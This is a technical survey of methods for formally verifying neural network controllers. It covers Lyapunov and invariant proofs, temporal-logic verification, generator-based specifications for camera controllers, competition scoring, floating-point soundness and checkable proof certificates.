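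The lsnc_relu benchmark concerns a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Its single file contains a trained controller, a trained Lyapunov function and a small network that approximates the quadrotor's motion. Each query tests whether the stability condition holds in a randomly chosen ring of states, c₁ < V(x) < c₂. The ring excludes the target, where V and its decrease both shrink to zero and small numerical errors could change the result. A proof for one ring shows only that the state moves inwards while it is in that ring, so a stability proof needs rings that cover the whole region and a separate argument near the target.

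On this benchmark, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, a tool that two researchers built with an AI coding agent, decided all 80 queries. NNV found nine of the 12 violations and PyRAT found eight, but neither proved any of the rings.

### Differential dynamic logic

Somebody has to find the invariant, and control engineers have already done so for many plants. Teuber and colleagues reuse their results. They start with a control envelope, a rule that specifies all the safe actions in each state without choosing one.

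Their main example is a cruise control. Let p be the gap to the car ahead, v the speed at which the gap changes (negative when it shrinks), B the strongest braking, and T the longest time between two control decisions. The safe set p > 0 is not an invariant, because a fast car with a tiny gap will crash whatever it does. The invariant adds that the car can still stop in time:

p > 0 and v² ≤ 2Bp.

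The envelope always permits full braking. It permits the car to keep its speed only if full braking would still be enough after a delay of T, which means v² < 2B(p + Tv). Other accelerations must pass a similar test. In the experiments, B is 100 and T is 0.1. With a gap of 5 and v = −25, full braking takes a distance of 25²/200 = 3.125, so the state is in the invariant. Keeping the speed for one period would shrink the gap to 2.5, which is less than the braking distance, so the envelope forbids it.

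Differential dynamic logic can state the safety of such a system as one formula, because its programs may contain differential equations. In this logic, [α]ψ means that ψ is true after every possible run of the program α. The cruise control's formula is

start → [(controller; plant)*] p > 0.

The star means that the two parts repeat any number of times. The plant's equations may run for any time up to T in each round, so the formula covers every moment of a trip of any length, including those between control decisions. Engineers prove the formula for the envelope in KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover for this logic. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) later applied the prover to neural car control.

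To replace the envelope with a network, Teuber and colleagues derive a single-network property:

for every state in the invariant, the envelope permits the network's action.

The query asserts the invariant and the negation of the envelope's rule. If a sound verifier returns unsat, the safety formula also holds with the network as the controller. The proof again uses induction. The envelope could have chosen the network's action, so the next state is in the invariant too. Vehicle's car proof has the same structure, but its induction was written by hand for that one car. A sat result does not prove that the network is unsafe, because an action outside the envelope may still be safe.

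The invariant contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues' tool, N³V, bounds each curve above and below with straight-line pieces and passes the resulting linear queries to the verifier nnenum. When nnenum returns a counterexample, the network is exactly linear in some region around it, so an exact solver can check the original curved condition there using only as many variables as the network has inputs. This makes the method complete for ReLU networks.

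#### The experiments

For cruise control, Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 neurons. N³V found that the network chose unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and simulated runs from those regions ended in crashes. They retrained the network twice, starting about 13% of the training runs in the unsafe regions. N³V then took 124 seconds to prove the network safe for unlimited time, except for gaps below 0.08 at low speeds, where the car needs a separate emergency brake. The paper's comparison table still lists the tool's coverage as 100% of the states.

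Closed-loop tools did far worse on this problem. On 0.009% of the states, NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, and the other tools proved nothing. Teuber and colleagues also used NNV to check whether any run leaves the invariant. NNV could not represent the curved set, so they left out a strip along its edge. With one choice of settings, NNV then verified the original network, even though that network crashes. A wrong action is most dangerous in the omitted states, because the car can barely stop in time near the edge.

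The largest experiment concerns networks that advise pilots to climb or descend, with 270 ReLUs each. The network in use depends on the previous advisory, and the intruder flies level:

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | holds | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | holds | 0.28 h |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a given rate | violated | 3.7 to 5.5 h each |

In one violation, the network reversed a climb advisory to a descent, and the aircraft came dangerously close six seconds later. The pilot could have avoided this. All the violations start inside the invariant, where a safe advisory exists, unlike some violations in the competition's VerticalCAS benchmark.

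The two positive verdicts prove less than safety for unlimited time. They exclude the advisory "clear of conflict", and both networks have counterexamples when the intruder climbs or descends. The next advisory also determines which network takes over, so an induction over a whole encounter works only if every network that can take over satisfies its property.

In the last experiment, a network steered an airship through random winds for 30,000 steps without a crash, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions are dangerous only under particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occur in random wind.

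### Unlimited LTL for agents with memory

Invariants prove "always", but LTL has other operators with no time limit. Hosseini and colleagues verify properties written in full LTL for one or more agents in an environment that may respond to the same actions in several ways. Their agents can have memory, as recurrent networks do. The state then includes both the plant's state and the stored values, and an invariant has to bound both.

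They prove that a formula limited to a fixed number of steps is decidable when linear pieces describe the networks and the environment. With unlimited operators, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. A tool can still decide many cases by looking for particular kinds of evidence:

| Formula | Evidence that it holds | Evidence that it is violated |
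|---|---|---|
| □φ | an invariant in which φ is true everywhere | a finite run that reaches a state where φ is false |
| ◇φ | a number of steps within which every run reaches φ | a lasso without φ, or an invariant without φ |

A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state, so it can repeat the same loop forever. In the small system, the state −1 leads back to itself, which refutes "eventually x ≥ 0" for a run that starts there. "The trolley eventually reaches the dock" is also false for every start other than −1, but no lasso shows this because these runs never repeat a state. An invariant does show it, because if x is in (−1, 1], the next state is too, and this set does not contain −1.

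Hosseini and colleagues tested invariants on a cart that must keep a pole balanced forever, starting upright at the centre. For a policy with two recurrent layers of 16 neurons, their search proved all four limits on the pole's angle in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a policy with one 16-neuron layer, it quickly refuted all four. For a policy with one 32-neuron layer, it found an invariant for the tightest limit in 41 seconds but ran out of time on two looser limits, even though meeting the tightest limit means meeting those too. The proofs apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart's motion.

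### Ranking functions for "eventually"

Proving "eventually" by counting steps requires one deadline that works for all starting states, and there may be none. Suppose the small loop may start at any x ≥ 0, however large, and must eventually reach x ≤ −0.4. It takes three steps from x = 1 and 201 from x = 100, so no single deadline covers every starting state.

A ranking function solves this by assigning each state a whole number that is never negative and falls at every step until the run reaches the goal. Here, 2(x + 0.4) rounded up works for every x above −0.4, giving 3 for x = 1 and 201 for x = 100. A whole number can fall only finitely many times before it reaches zero, so every run reaches the goal.

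Whole numbers matter here because a real-valued function, such as the Lyapunov function x + 1, can fall at every step forever without reaching zero. A real-valued ranking function must therefore fall by at least some fixed amount each time.

Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, in *Let a Neural Network Be Your Invariant* (2025), combine an invariant I and a ranking function V to prove any LTL formula. They first translate the negated formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that follows the run and marks some of its own states as accepting. A run violates the formula exactly when the machine can visit accepting states infinitely often while following it. The proof then needs four conditions on the system and the machine together:

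- The starting states are in I.
- No step leaves I.
- V never rises along a step from a state in I.
- V falls whenever a step leaves an accepting state in I.

Since V can fall only finitely often, the machine visits accepting states only finitely often, and no run violates the formula.

In this work, a neural network represents I and V. A solver fits the network to sample steps, and a checker looks for states that break the conditions, which become new samples. The verified systems are digital hardware designs written in SystemVerilog, and the networks do not control them. On tasks that need both an invariant and a ranking function, the method was faster than the leading hardware model checkers in 61% of cases, and at least 100 times faster in 43%. On pure safety tasks it was no faster than the best existing tools. Hardware has finitely many states, so V automatically has a smallest value,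 which isn't guaranteed for a plant with continuous positions and speeds. If the solver finds no suitable network, Giacobbe and colleagues try a larger one, because the smaller one may simply have been too small.

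## Specifying controllers that take camera images

The specifications so far limit a few measured quantities, such as position or speed. A controller that steers by camera has one input for every pixel, and nobody knows how to write "all images of a left bend" as limits on pixel values. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) make the same point about images of a car five metres ahead in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. These images depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, as well as the distance.

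A box that limits each pixel separately can include images to which the requirement doesn't apply. Suppose a two-pixel camera replaces the trolley's position sensor. The first pixel has the value x + 1 + b and the second has the value b, where b is the lighting, between 0 and 0.5. The controller subtracts the second pixel from the first, which cancels the lighting, and then computes u as before. In the last half metre before the dock, u must not exceed 0.25. There x + 1 lies in [0, 0.25], so the first pixel ranges over [0, 0.75] and the second over [0, 0.5]. The box with these limits contains the image (0.75, 0), for which u = 0.75, so a verifier reports a violation. But that image shows a trolley 1.5 metres from the dock with b = 0, where the requirement doesn't apply.

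An engineer can add the missing condition for this camera by hand, requiring the difference between the pixels to lie in [0, 0.25]. Nobody can write down the corresponding conditions when the image has thousands of pixels and shows a real road.

### Changes to one photograph

One way around the problem is to start from a single photograph and allow small changes to its pixels, which gives a norm ball. The scene stays the same, so the correct action does too. But as Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, this captures only noise and misses changes such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway. (Sydney Katz, the first author, is not the Katz who developed Reluplex.)

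A box is also an imprecise description of the changes it does include. Changing a photograph's brightness multiplies every pixel by the same factor, but a box lets each pixel change independently, so it includes a huge number of noise patterns that no change in lighting produces. Brightness changes can be specified exactly by adding a layer in front of the controller that takes one input b and outputs the photograph multiplied by b. "Brightness between 80% and 120%" then becomes an interval for b.

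Camera movement is harder to specify. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026, which concerns object recognition rather than control, gives each pixel the range of values it takes as the camera moves. The best tools decided 99 of its 100 queries, but Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre as an example of the movement covered. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) avoids independent pixel ranges by computing constraints on the images directly from a three-dimensional model of the scene. The method covers a continuous range of camera positions, but it needs a model of every place the controller will see.

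### Generating images from scene variables

Katz and colleagues instead trained a network to produce the images. Their example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, steered by a network that takes images from a camera on the wing as input. The images come from a flight simulator and have only 8 × 16 greyscale pixels.

They used a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces an image for a given state, and the discriminator tries to distinguish generated images from real ones. Here, the generator takes as input the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two latent variables, whose meaning is determined by training. The latent variables are meant to account for differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a centreline dash is visible.

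The generator's output has the same format as the controller's input, so the two can be joined into a single network. If G is the generator and F the controller, the property becomes

for every z in Z, F(G(z)) is in A,

where z contains the scene variables and Z is an ordinary box. For the two-pixel camera, G(x, b) = (x + 1 + b, b), and the joined network computes exactly the same u as the original small controller. The docking property therefore holds for every lighting value from 0 to 0.5. For the aircraft, joining the networks reduces 128 inputs to four.

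Katz and colleagues also analysed the controller and aircraft in closed loop. They divided the states into 16,384 cells, bounded the steering angle in each, and computed which cells the aircraft could reach next. From most starting positions on the runway, an aircraft with a small heading error never leaves the runway. If it starts within 10 metres of the centreline with a heading error below 10 degrees, it reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

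These guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. The team measured the generator's coverage by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. These distances showed that an alternative generator missed large parts of the centreline dashes. But the training images all came from a 200-metre stretch of one runway, so the distances don't measure coverage of other places or weather. The team also reduced the range of the latent variables from [−1, 1] to [−0.8, 0.8] because images near the edges contained artefacts. Changing the range changes the specification, even though the English wording of the property stays the same.

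Two benchmarks in VNN-COMP 2026 use generators of this kind. LinearizeNN joins the taxiing generator to its controller, and nine tools decided all 60 queries. The cGAN benchmark checks a generator of road images instead of a controller. The generator takes a requested distance to the vehicle ahead and four latent variables, and a discriminator estimates the distance from the generated image. The property to verify is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance over a small range of inputs. The images have 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels, and some of the networks are vision transformers. The best tools proved 8 of the 21 queries and found violations in 12. A violation shows that the generator and the discriminator disagree, but doesn't show which one is wrong.

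### SEVIN

Parameshwaran and Wang use a different kind of generator in their method, SEVIN. They recorded images and steering actions while the CARLA driving simulator's autopilot drove a car around a track, reduced the images to 80 × 64 grey pixels, and trained a variational autoencoder on them. Its encoder E compresses an image into a code of eight latent variables, and its decoder D rebuilds the image from the code. Training also makes the codes follow a mixture of 16 normal distributions, which tends to place similar images close together.

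SEVIN turns these codes into input sets in four steps:

1. Group the images by steering action, for example all images with an action between 0.1 and 0.4.
2. Collect codes for each group, keeping only those within two standard deviations of the group's mean.
3. Take the smallest convex polytope that contains these codes, and enlarge it slightly in every direction to include variations.
4. Join the decoder to the controller, giving H(z) = F(D(z)), and verify H on the polytope.

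The joined network has eight inputs instead of 5,120. Parameshwaran and Wang call the method interpretable because each polytope corresponds to a range of steering actions, although they don't say what the individual latent variables represent.

The five formulas all begin with "for every z in the polytope". Negative values steer left:

| Formula | Type | Steering action of the grouped images | Required output H(z) |
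|---|---|---|---|
| φ₁ | safety | negative | at most 0 |
| φ₂ | safety | positive | at least 0 |
| φ₃ | performance | −0.4 to −0.1 | −0.4 to −0.1 |
| φ₄ | performance | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| φ₅ | performance | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.4 |

As a VNN-LIB query, φ₅ consists of the polytope's inequalities and the line `(assert (or (< Y[0] 0.1) (> Y[0] 0.4)))`. The safety formulas are weak on their own, since a controller that always outputs 0 satisfies both but leaves the road at the first bend. The performance formulas φ₃ and φ₅ rule out that controller.

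### Results

Parameshwaran and Wang checked two controllers, NvidiaNet and the larger ResNet18, with α,β-CROWN. They also trained new autoencoders on images with altered brightness or vertical motion blur and repeated the checks. The result tables contain the following verdicts:

| Images | NvidiaNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | all satisfied | all satisfied |
| Brightness 80–120% | φ₅ unsatisfied | all satisfied |
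| Brightness 60–140% | φ₅ unsatisfied | all satisfied |
| Brightness 50–150% | not tested | φ₂ and φ₅ unsatisfied |
| Blur of 1–2 pixels | all satisfied | all satisfied |
| Blur of 3–4 pixels | φ₅ unsatisfied | all satisfied |
| Blur of 5–6 pixels | not tested | all satisfied |

Each check on clean images took less than a second. The property did not hold in five of the 50 checks on altered images. These five are labeled "UNSAT" in the paper, although a solver's "UNSAT" normally means that the property holds.

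The paper's text and table give different results for motion blur. According to the text, φ₅ fails for NvidiaNet at both levels of blur, and ResNet18 begins to fail at the strongest level. In the table, NvidiaNet satisfies φ₅ at the lowest level, and ResNet18 satisfies all five formulas even at the strongest. The conclusion that ResNet18 is more robust holds in both cases. At the levels tested on both controllers, the table shows three failures for NvidiaNet and none for ResNet18.

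For comparison, Parameshwaran and Wang checked the two safety formulas under brightness changes directly on the pixels. This took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds per formula, against 0.4 to 0.7 seconds with SEVIN. However, the two methods check different sets of images, and the times don't include training the autoencoder.

### What the polytopes assume

The first step of SEVIN requires an action for each image. In the description of the data, this is the action the autopilot recorded, but the formula that defines the groups uses F(x), the output of the controller under test.

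If the controller's own output defines the groups, a controller that steers the wrong way can still satisfy the formulas. Suppose somebody reverses the sign of the output, so that the car steers right on every left bend. The images of left bends then move into the group for positive steering, and the reversed controller gives positive outputs for them. Because the five formulas are symmetric, the reversed controller satisfies all of them whenever the original does, so the formulas would test only whether the controller behaves consistently on images between the recorded ones. Grouping by the autopilot's actions avoids this problem, as would grouping by the curvature of the road, which a simulator can supply.

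Lemma 2 of the paper has a related problem. It states that every point in a polytope decodes to an image whose action lies in the group's range. If "action" means the controller's output, this is what the verifier is supposed to establish, and any genuine violation of φ₅ would refute the lemma. The proof relies on the decoder being continuous and on every point of the polytope being a weighted average of the collected codes, but these two facts don't imply the lemma. For example, the network ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) is continuous and outputs 1 at both z = −1 and z = 1, but it outputs 0 at z = 0.

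If "action" means the correct action for the scene, then under the lemma a blend of two left-bend codes decodes to another left bend. This is plausible for a well-trained autoencoder, but it needs evidence, such as an independent check of decoded samples. The verifier bounds H over the whole polytope without relying on the lemma, but the lemma matters when someone reads the verdict as a statement about left bends.

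### From decoded images to camera images

The verdict also covers only images that the decoder can produce. Eight numbers cannot reproduce every detail of 5,120 pixels, so a real photograph almost never matches a decoded image exactly. In the two-pixel example, a reflection might add 0.1 to the first pixel only. The trolley would then drive at 0.35 instead of 0.25 when it is half a metre from the dock. The generator has no variable for reflections, so the proof doesn't cover this case.

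Parameshwaran and Wang address this with an explicit assumption. The rebuilt image may differ from the original, but the controller's outputs for the two must differ by at most ε, and they aim for an ε of about one hundredth of the output. This is a sensible condition, because details that the controller ignores don't matter. Together with a proof, it gives a guarantee for a camera image I in two steps:

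- If the code E(I) lies in the polytope, the proof shows that the output for the rebuilt image is in the permitted range.
- The output for I differs from that output by at most ε, so it lies within ε of the permitted range.

If the error is at most 1% of the output for every image, it cannot change the sign of the steering action, so φ₁ and φ₂ carry over unchanged. An upper limit of 0.4 becomes about 0.404.

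The paper states only the target for ε, so somebody still has to measure ε on new images to support the assumption. Training images won't do, because an autoencoder usually rebuilds those best. If 3,000 new images from the same conditions all stayed within ε, we could be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of such images exceed it. A ten-second drive at 20 images per second uses 200 images, so this rate would still allow an average of one image beyond ε in every five drives.

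The code must also lie in the polytope, and the two-standard-deviation limit deliberately excludes unusual images. With eight independent, normally distributed variables, about 31% of codes lie outside that limit in at least one variable. The enlargement recovers some of these codes, but probably not the rare scenes that matter most for safety.

Training can directly reduce the error in the controller's output. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, penalise their generator whenever the controller reacts differently to a generated image and the real one. They also give more weight to pixels that affect the action when covered. This reduces the average error but doesn't limit the largest one, and they leave it to future work to bound the difference from the real system.

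### Closing the loop

SEVIN verifies single outputs, and Parameshwaran and Wang leave analysis with the plant to future work. Cai and colleagues extend the closed-loop approach of Katz and colleagues by joining the generator, the controller and the plant into one network. They chain several copies of this network to cover several steps, which preserves the dependence between state and action. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final reachable set was 175% larger than theirs. They state that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

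Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables, so their generator produces one image for each state. They can then verify STL formulas on the loop, for example that a car never hits the vehicle ahead and stops within a given distance of it. Their bounds on the margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN. But this generator doesn't represent variation in lighting or weather, so the narrower bounds partly reflect a weaker specification.

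*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latent variables but ties each one to a physical quantity, such as the lighting. An engineer can then specify a range of conditions instead of a range of unexplained numbers. On colour images of a road, the paper's generator reproduced unseen images better than a cGAN with about 130 times as many parameters, scoring 0.823 for structural similarity against the cGAN's 0.489, where 1 means identical.

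Their test case is a car that must brake before an obstacle, with starting distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells:

| Generator and method | Holds | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN, grey images, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| cGAN, grey images, Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Physical latent variables, colour images, Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

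The complete result in the second row took 1,043 hours of GPU time. In the third row, the tool had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved cells. Most of the violations are weak evidence of a fault in the controller, because in about 32% of the starting states no controller could stop the car in time. Full braking decelerates it at 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs 57 metres to stop from the highest speed.

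The method also lets the latent variables change at every 0.05-second step. A proof therefore covers both constant and flickering lighting, but a violation may depend on flicker that never occurs on a road. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generator on simulated images, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee relates it to a real camera.

For the colour images, they also replaced the part of the controller that estimates distance, because the original uses attention, an operation that verifiers bound poorly. In about ten hours of GPU time, their procedure verified 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The replacement was less accurate, with an average distance error of 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 metres for the attention network.

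## Reading the result: satisfied, violated or unknown

Verification tools use the same words for opposite results. A VNN-LIB query describes a violation, so "unsat" means that the property holds. Parameshwaran and Wang write that their steering specifications adhere to the VNN-LIB standard, and they checked them with a VNN-LIB solver, α,β-CROWN. But their result tables print "SAT" when a property holds, because they apply the word to the formula and not to the query. ARCH-COMP, the closed-loop competition, avoids both words:

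| Verdict | VNN-LIB solvers | Parameshwaran and Wang | ARCH-COMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | unsat | SAT | verified |
| violated | sat | UNSAT | falsified |
| unknown | unknown, or a timeout | UNSAT | unknown |

Testing two properties with known answers shows which convention a tool follows. On [−1, 1], the small controller satisfies u ≤ 1 and violates u ≤ 0.8, for example at x = 0, where u = 1. A VNN-LIB solver should return unsat for the first and sat for the second. If it returns sat for both, the cause is usually a missing negation or a tool that lacks strict inequalities and so checks u ≥ 1, which holds at x = 0, instead of u > 1. Replacing u ≤ 1 with u ≤ 1.1 rules out the second cause and makes the proof easier for an incomplete tool.

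### What each verdict means for the controller

If a property holds, the network produces a permitted output for every input in the set, including inputs that nobody tested. The verdict applies only to the network file, the input set and the arithmetic that the verifier used.

If a property is violated, at least one input fails, but the verdict doesn't show how common such inputs are. On [−1, 1], "u ≤ 0.8" fails for 60% of the inputs and "u ≥ 0.001" for only 0.05%, but both get the same verdict. The share of failing inputs also doesn't show how often the failure occurs in operation. The trolley slows down as it approaches the dock, so every long run eventually violates "u ≥ 0.001". A run from x = 1 does so at step 12 and at every later step. An engineer can count violations in simulated runs or compute the whole set of failing inputs, which the verifier NNV can do with its exact analysis,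 according to Ladner and colleagues.

An unknown result or a timeout gives no information either way. More time, more splitting or another verifier may still decide the property.

The tables by Parameshwaran and Wang don't separate "violated" from "unknown". They mark a specification as satisfied if the tool, α,β-CROWN, can prove it, and unsatisfied otherwise, so "UNSAT" covers both a counterexample and a failed proof attempt. Every SAT entry has a running time, but the five UNSAT entries have a dash. A reader can't tell whether the tool found a failing image or stopped without a result.

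This affects the paper's conclusion that ResNet18 is more robust than NvidiaNet. If α,β-CROWN merely failed to prove φ₅ for NvidiaNet, the results show which network is easier to verify, not which one steers better. One latent vector for each UNSAT entry, with the steering action it produces, would show whether the network actually violates the property.

### Replaying a counterexample

A counterexample is easy to check. The engineer confirms that the input lies in the input set, runs the network on it, and compares the output with the limit. This run should use the software and hardware that will control the plant. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that a counterexample from a verifier that calculates with real numbers may not exist in the floating-point network. Researchers have reported such cases on some VNN-COMP benchmarks.

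VNN-COMP gives 10 points for correctly reporting that a property is satisfied or violated, nothing for an unknown result or a timeout, and −150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it guesses right more than 93.75% of the time. When tools disagree, a tool that reports a violation must supply a counterexample. If the counterexample is valid, the organisers count "unsat" answers, which claim that the property is satisfied, as wrong, so a wrong proof can go unnoticed if no tool finds a counterexample.

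Until 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. But a tolerance changes the problem, so a property that holds can still have an accepted counterexample. For example, the docking property, u ≤ 0.25 for every x in [−1, −0.75], holds. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one tool could prove the property while another returned x = −0.74995, where u = 0.25005. This input lies outside the set but within the tolerance, so both tools would get full points for contradictory answers.

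The 2026 rules allow no tolerance on inputs. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for running ONNX files, and ignore the output the tool reported. If the new output meets the query's constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct. If it meets them only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the counterexample is classed separately. It still earns full points but can't be used to prove another tool wrong.

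Contradictory answers can still both score under this rule. At x = −0.75, u is exactly 0.25, which is not a violation but is within 10⁻⁴ of one. A tool that returns this input as a counterexample gets 10 points, and so does a tool that proves the property, but the false counterexample can't make the second tool lose 150 points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the details of the arithmetic may also change how borderline cases are classified. Someone who considers an excess of 0.0001 harmless in a real controller should write that into the specified limit, where others can see it, and keep the check exact.

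The competition recorded these errors in its regular track:

| Tool | Correct answers | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 254 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |

The other five tools had none. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The results fit this explanation, since all 254 of Agate's correct answers are proofs. Without Agate, about 0.7% of the scored answers were wrong or lacked a counterexample. The published count combines these two problems, so it doesn't show how often a tool certified a false property, which is the more dangerous mistake for a controller.

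### Errors in proofs

An unsat answer comes with no input to replay, and rounding can make it misleading. As Cordeiro and colleagues recount, Jia and Rinard published an algorithm in 2021 that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties that verifiers have proved for real numbers. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) note that this attack works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. They show that the order of operations matters too.

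In 32-bit floating point, the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 depends on the order of addition. Adding the numbers from left to right gives 0, because 16,777,217 needs one more significant bit than the format has and rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding the two large numbers first gives 1. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic and adds the large numbers first computes the interval [1, 1], which is correct for real numbers, but the deployed program may output 0. More precise arithmetic in the verifier would not help, since its answer is already exact.

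Szász and colleagues prove that interval analysis and its variants can miss the deployed output in this way. They also built networks that behave differently under a particular precision or order of operations, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. On parallel hardware, the order of operations can change between runs.

Such networks are a serious concern for someone who receives a controller from an untrusted supplier. An engineer who trained the network is more likely to face small rounding errors, and can guard against them by proving the property with some slack. For the small controller in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding x + 1 and then subtracting changes u by at most 2⁻²⁴, so any property that holds with more slack than this also holds for the running program. A larger network needs its own error bound that covers every order of operations the hardware may use.

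Integer arithmetic is another option, because the order of additions doesn't affect the result unless a number exceeds the available range. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point networks with bounded rounding error as a way to get proofs that apply to the deployed network. But according to Cordeiro and colleagues, integer networks require different methods from those in the mainstream verifiers.

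Some researchers verify the network's actual floating-point code. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) packages each network, its property and the required libraries into a single C file that general software verifiers can analyse. Cordeiro and colleagues report that such verifiers have struggled with the size of neural network code. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also addresses floating-point execution, but for robustness properties.

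Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. *SoundnessBench* tests for these with 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, and it exposed bugs in the well-established tools α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. All SoundnessBench instances in the 2025 competition had counterexamples, so Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, treat an unsat answer on any of them as a likely bug.

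A tool could pass that test by always answering sat if nobody checked its counterexamples. The SAT ReLU benchmark covers both kinds of error because half of its 100 problems are satisfiable and half are not. Edoardo Manino built it from logical formulas with known answers, turning each into a network and a query that is satisfiable exactly when the formula is. The network's inputs stand for true (1) and false (0). One part of the network evaluates the formula, and the other detects inputs between 0 and 1, which the query excludes. For instance, the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) could detect them, because on [0, 1] it is zero only at 0 and 1.

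ACT, another entrant in the 2026 competition, looks for bugs while it runs by evaluating the network on sample inputs and checking that the results lie inside the bounds it has computed. Users of other tools can do the same with any published bounds. A single value outside the bounds reveals an error, though agreement on every sample doesn't prove the bounds are right.

Finally, an unsat answer may not be a proof. SobolBox, for example, relies on sampled estimates. The competition credited it with 204 unsat answers and recorded only two errors of any kind, so its unsat answers were usually right. NNV and its successor n2v can prove properties, but for large networks they also offer conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses sampled outputs to calculate a range likely to contain the output for a new random input.

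A statistical guarantee can hold even when the property is false. At least 99.9% of inputs to the small controller give u ≥ 0.001, but every long run of the trolley ends among the exceptions. So anyone who relies on an unsat answer should find out which method produced it.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can support an unsat answer with a proof certificate, a record that a separate and much simpler program can check. This avoids having to verify the verifier, which *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes as close to infeasible for a mature tool.

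Suppose a verifier has to prove that the next state of the small loop, x − 0.5u, never exceeds 0.5 for x in [−1, 1]. A violation would satisfy x − 0.5u > 0.5, which is the same as −x + 0.5u < −0.5. The verifier splits the problem at x = 0, where the second neuron switches, and lists some inequalities with a multiplier for each:

| Case | Inequality | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | x − u ≤ −1 | 0.5 | 0.5x − 0.5u ≤ −0.5 |
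| | x ≤ 0 | 0.5 | 0.5x ≤ 0 |
| | −x + 0.5u < −0.5 | 1 | −x + 0.5u < −0.5 |
| x ≥ 0 | −u ≤ −1 | 0.5 | −0.5u ≤ −0.5 |
| | x ≤ 1 | 1 | x ≤ 1 |
| | −x + 0.5u < −0.5 | 1 | −x + 0.5u < −0.5 |

The first inequality in each case comes from the network, since u = x + 1 when x ≤ 0 and u = 1 when x ≥ 0. Adding the products cancels x and u, leaving 0 < −1 in the first case and 0 < 0 in the second. Both are impossible, so no violation exists.

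By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a finite system of linear inequalities has no solution. The verifier may need a long search to find them, but the checker only has to multiply and add to check them. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole input set and that the inequalities match the network.

For larger networks the certificate is a tree. Each branching point records a case split and each leaf contains the multipliers for one case, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the tree's size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Both papers study ways to make certificates smaller.

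Marabou produces certificates for unsat answers and includes a checker, but the checker uses floating-point arithmetic. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a second checker, written in Imandra, that uses exact arithmetic but is slower. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) also uses exact arithmetic, with fractions as multipliers, so that users needn't trust the solver. According to Roy and colleagues, vague query languages have held this work back because a certificate needs an exact statement of what it proves. VNN-COMP doesn't yet require certificates for unsat answers, but Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a long-term goal.

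A certificate protects against bugs in the verifier, but not against rounding in the deployed controller unless the certified inequalities account for it.

### After a violation

The docking property fails with a sensor error of 5 centimetres because, as calculated earlier, the network commands 0.275 metres per second at a measured distance of 0.55 metres, above the limit of 0.25.

The engineer should first find out whether the failing input can occur. This one can, because of the sensor error. Some other counterexamples can't occur in practice, such as one that sets an on/off switch to 0.5. The engineer can reasonably exclude these from the input set if there is a reason they can't occur, such as the design of the switch or a reachable set that doesn't contain them. Their absence from a few recorded runs is not enough reason to exclude them.

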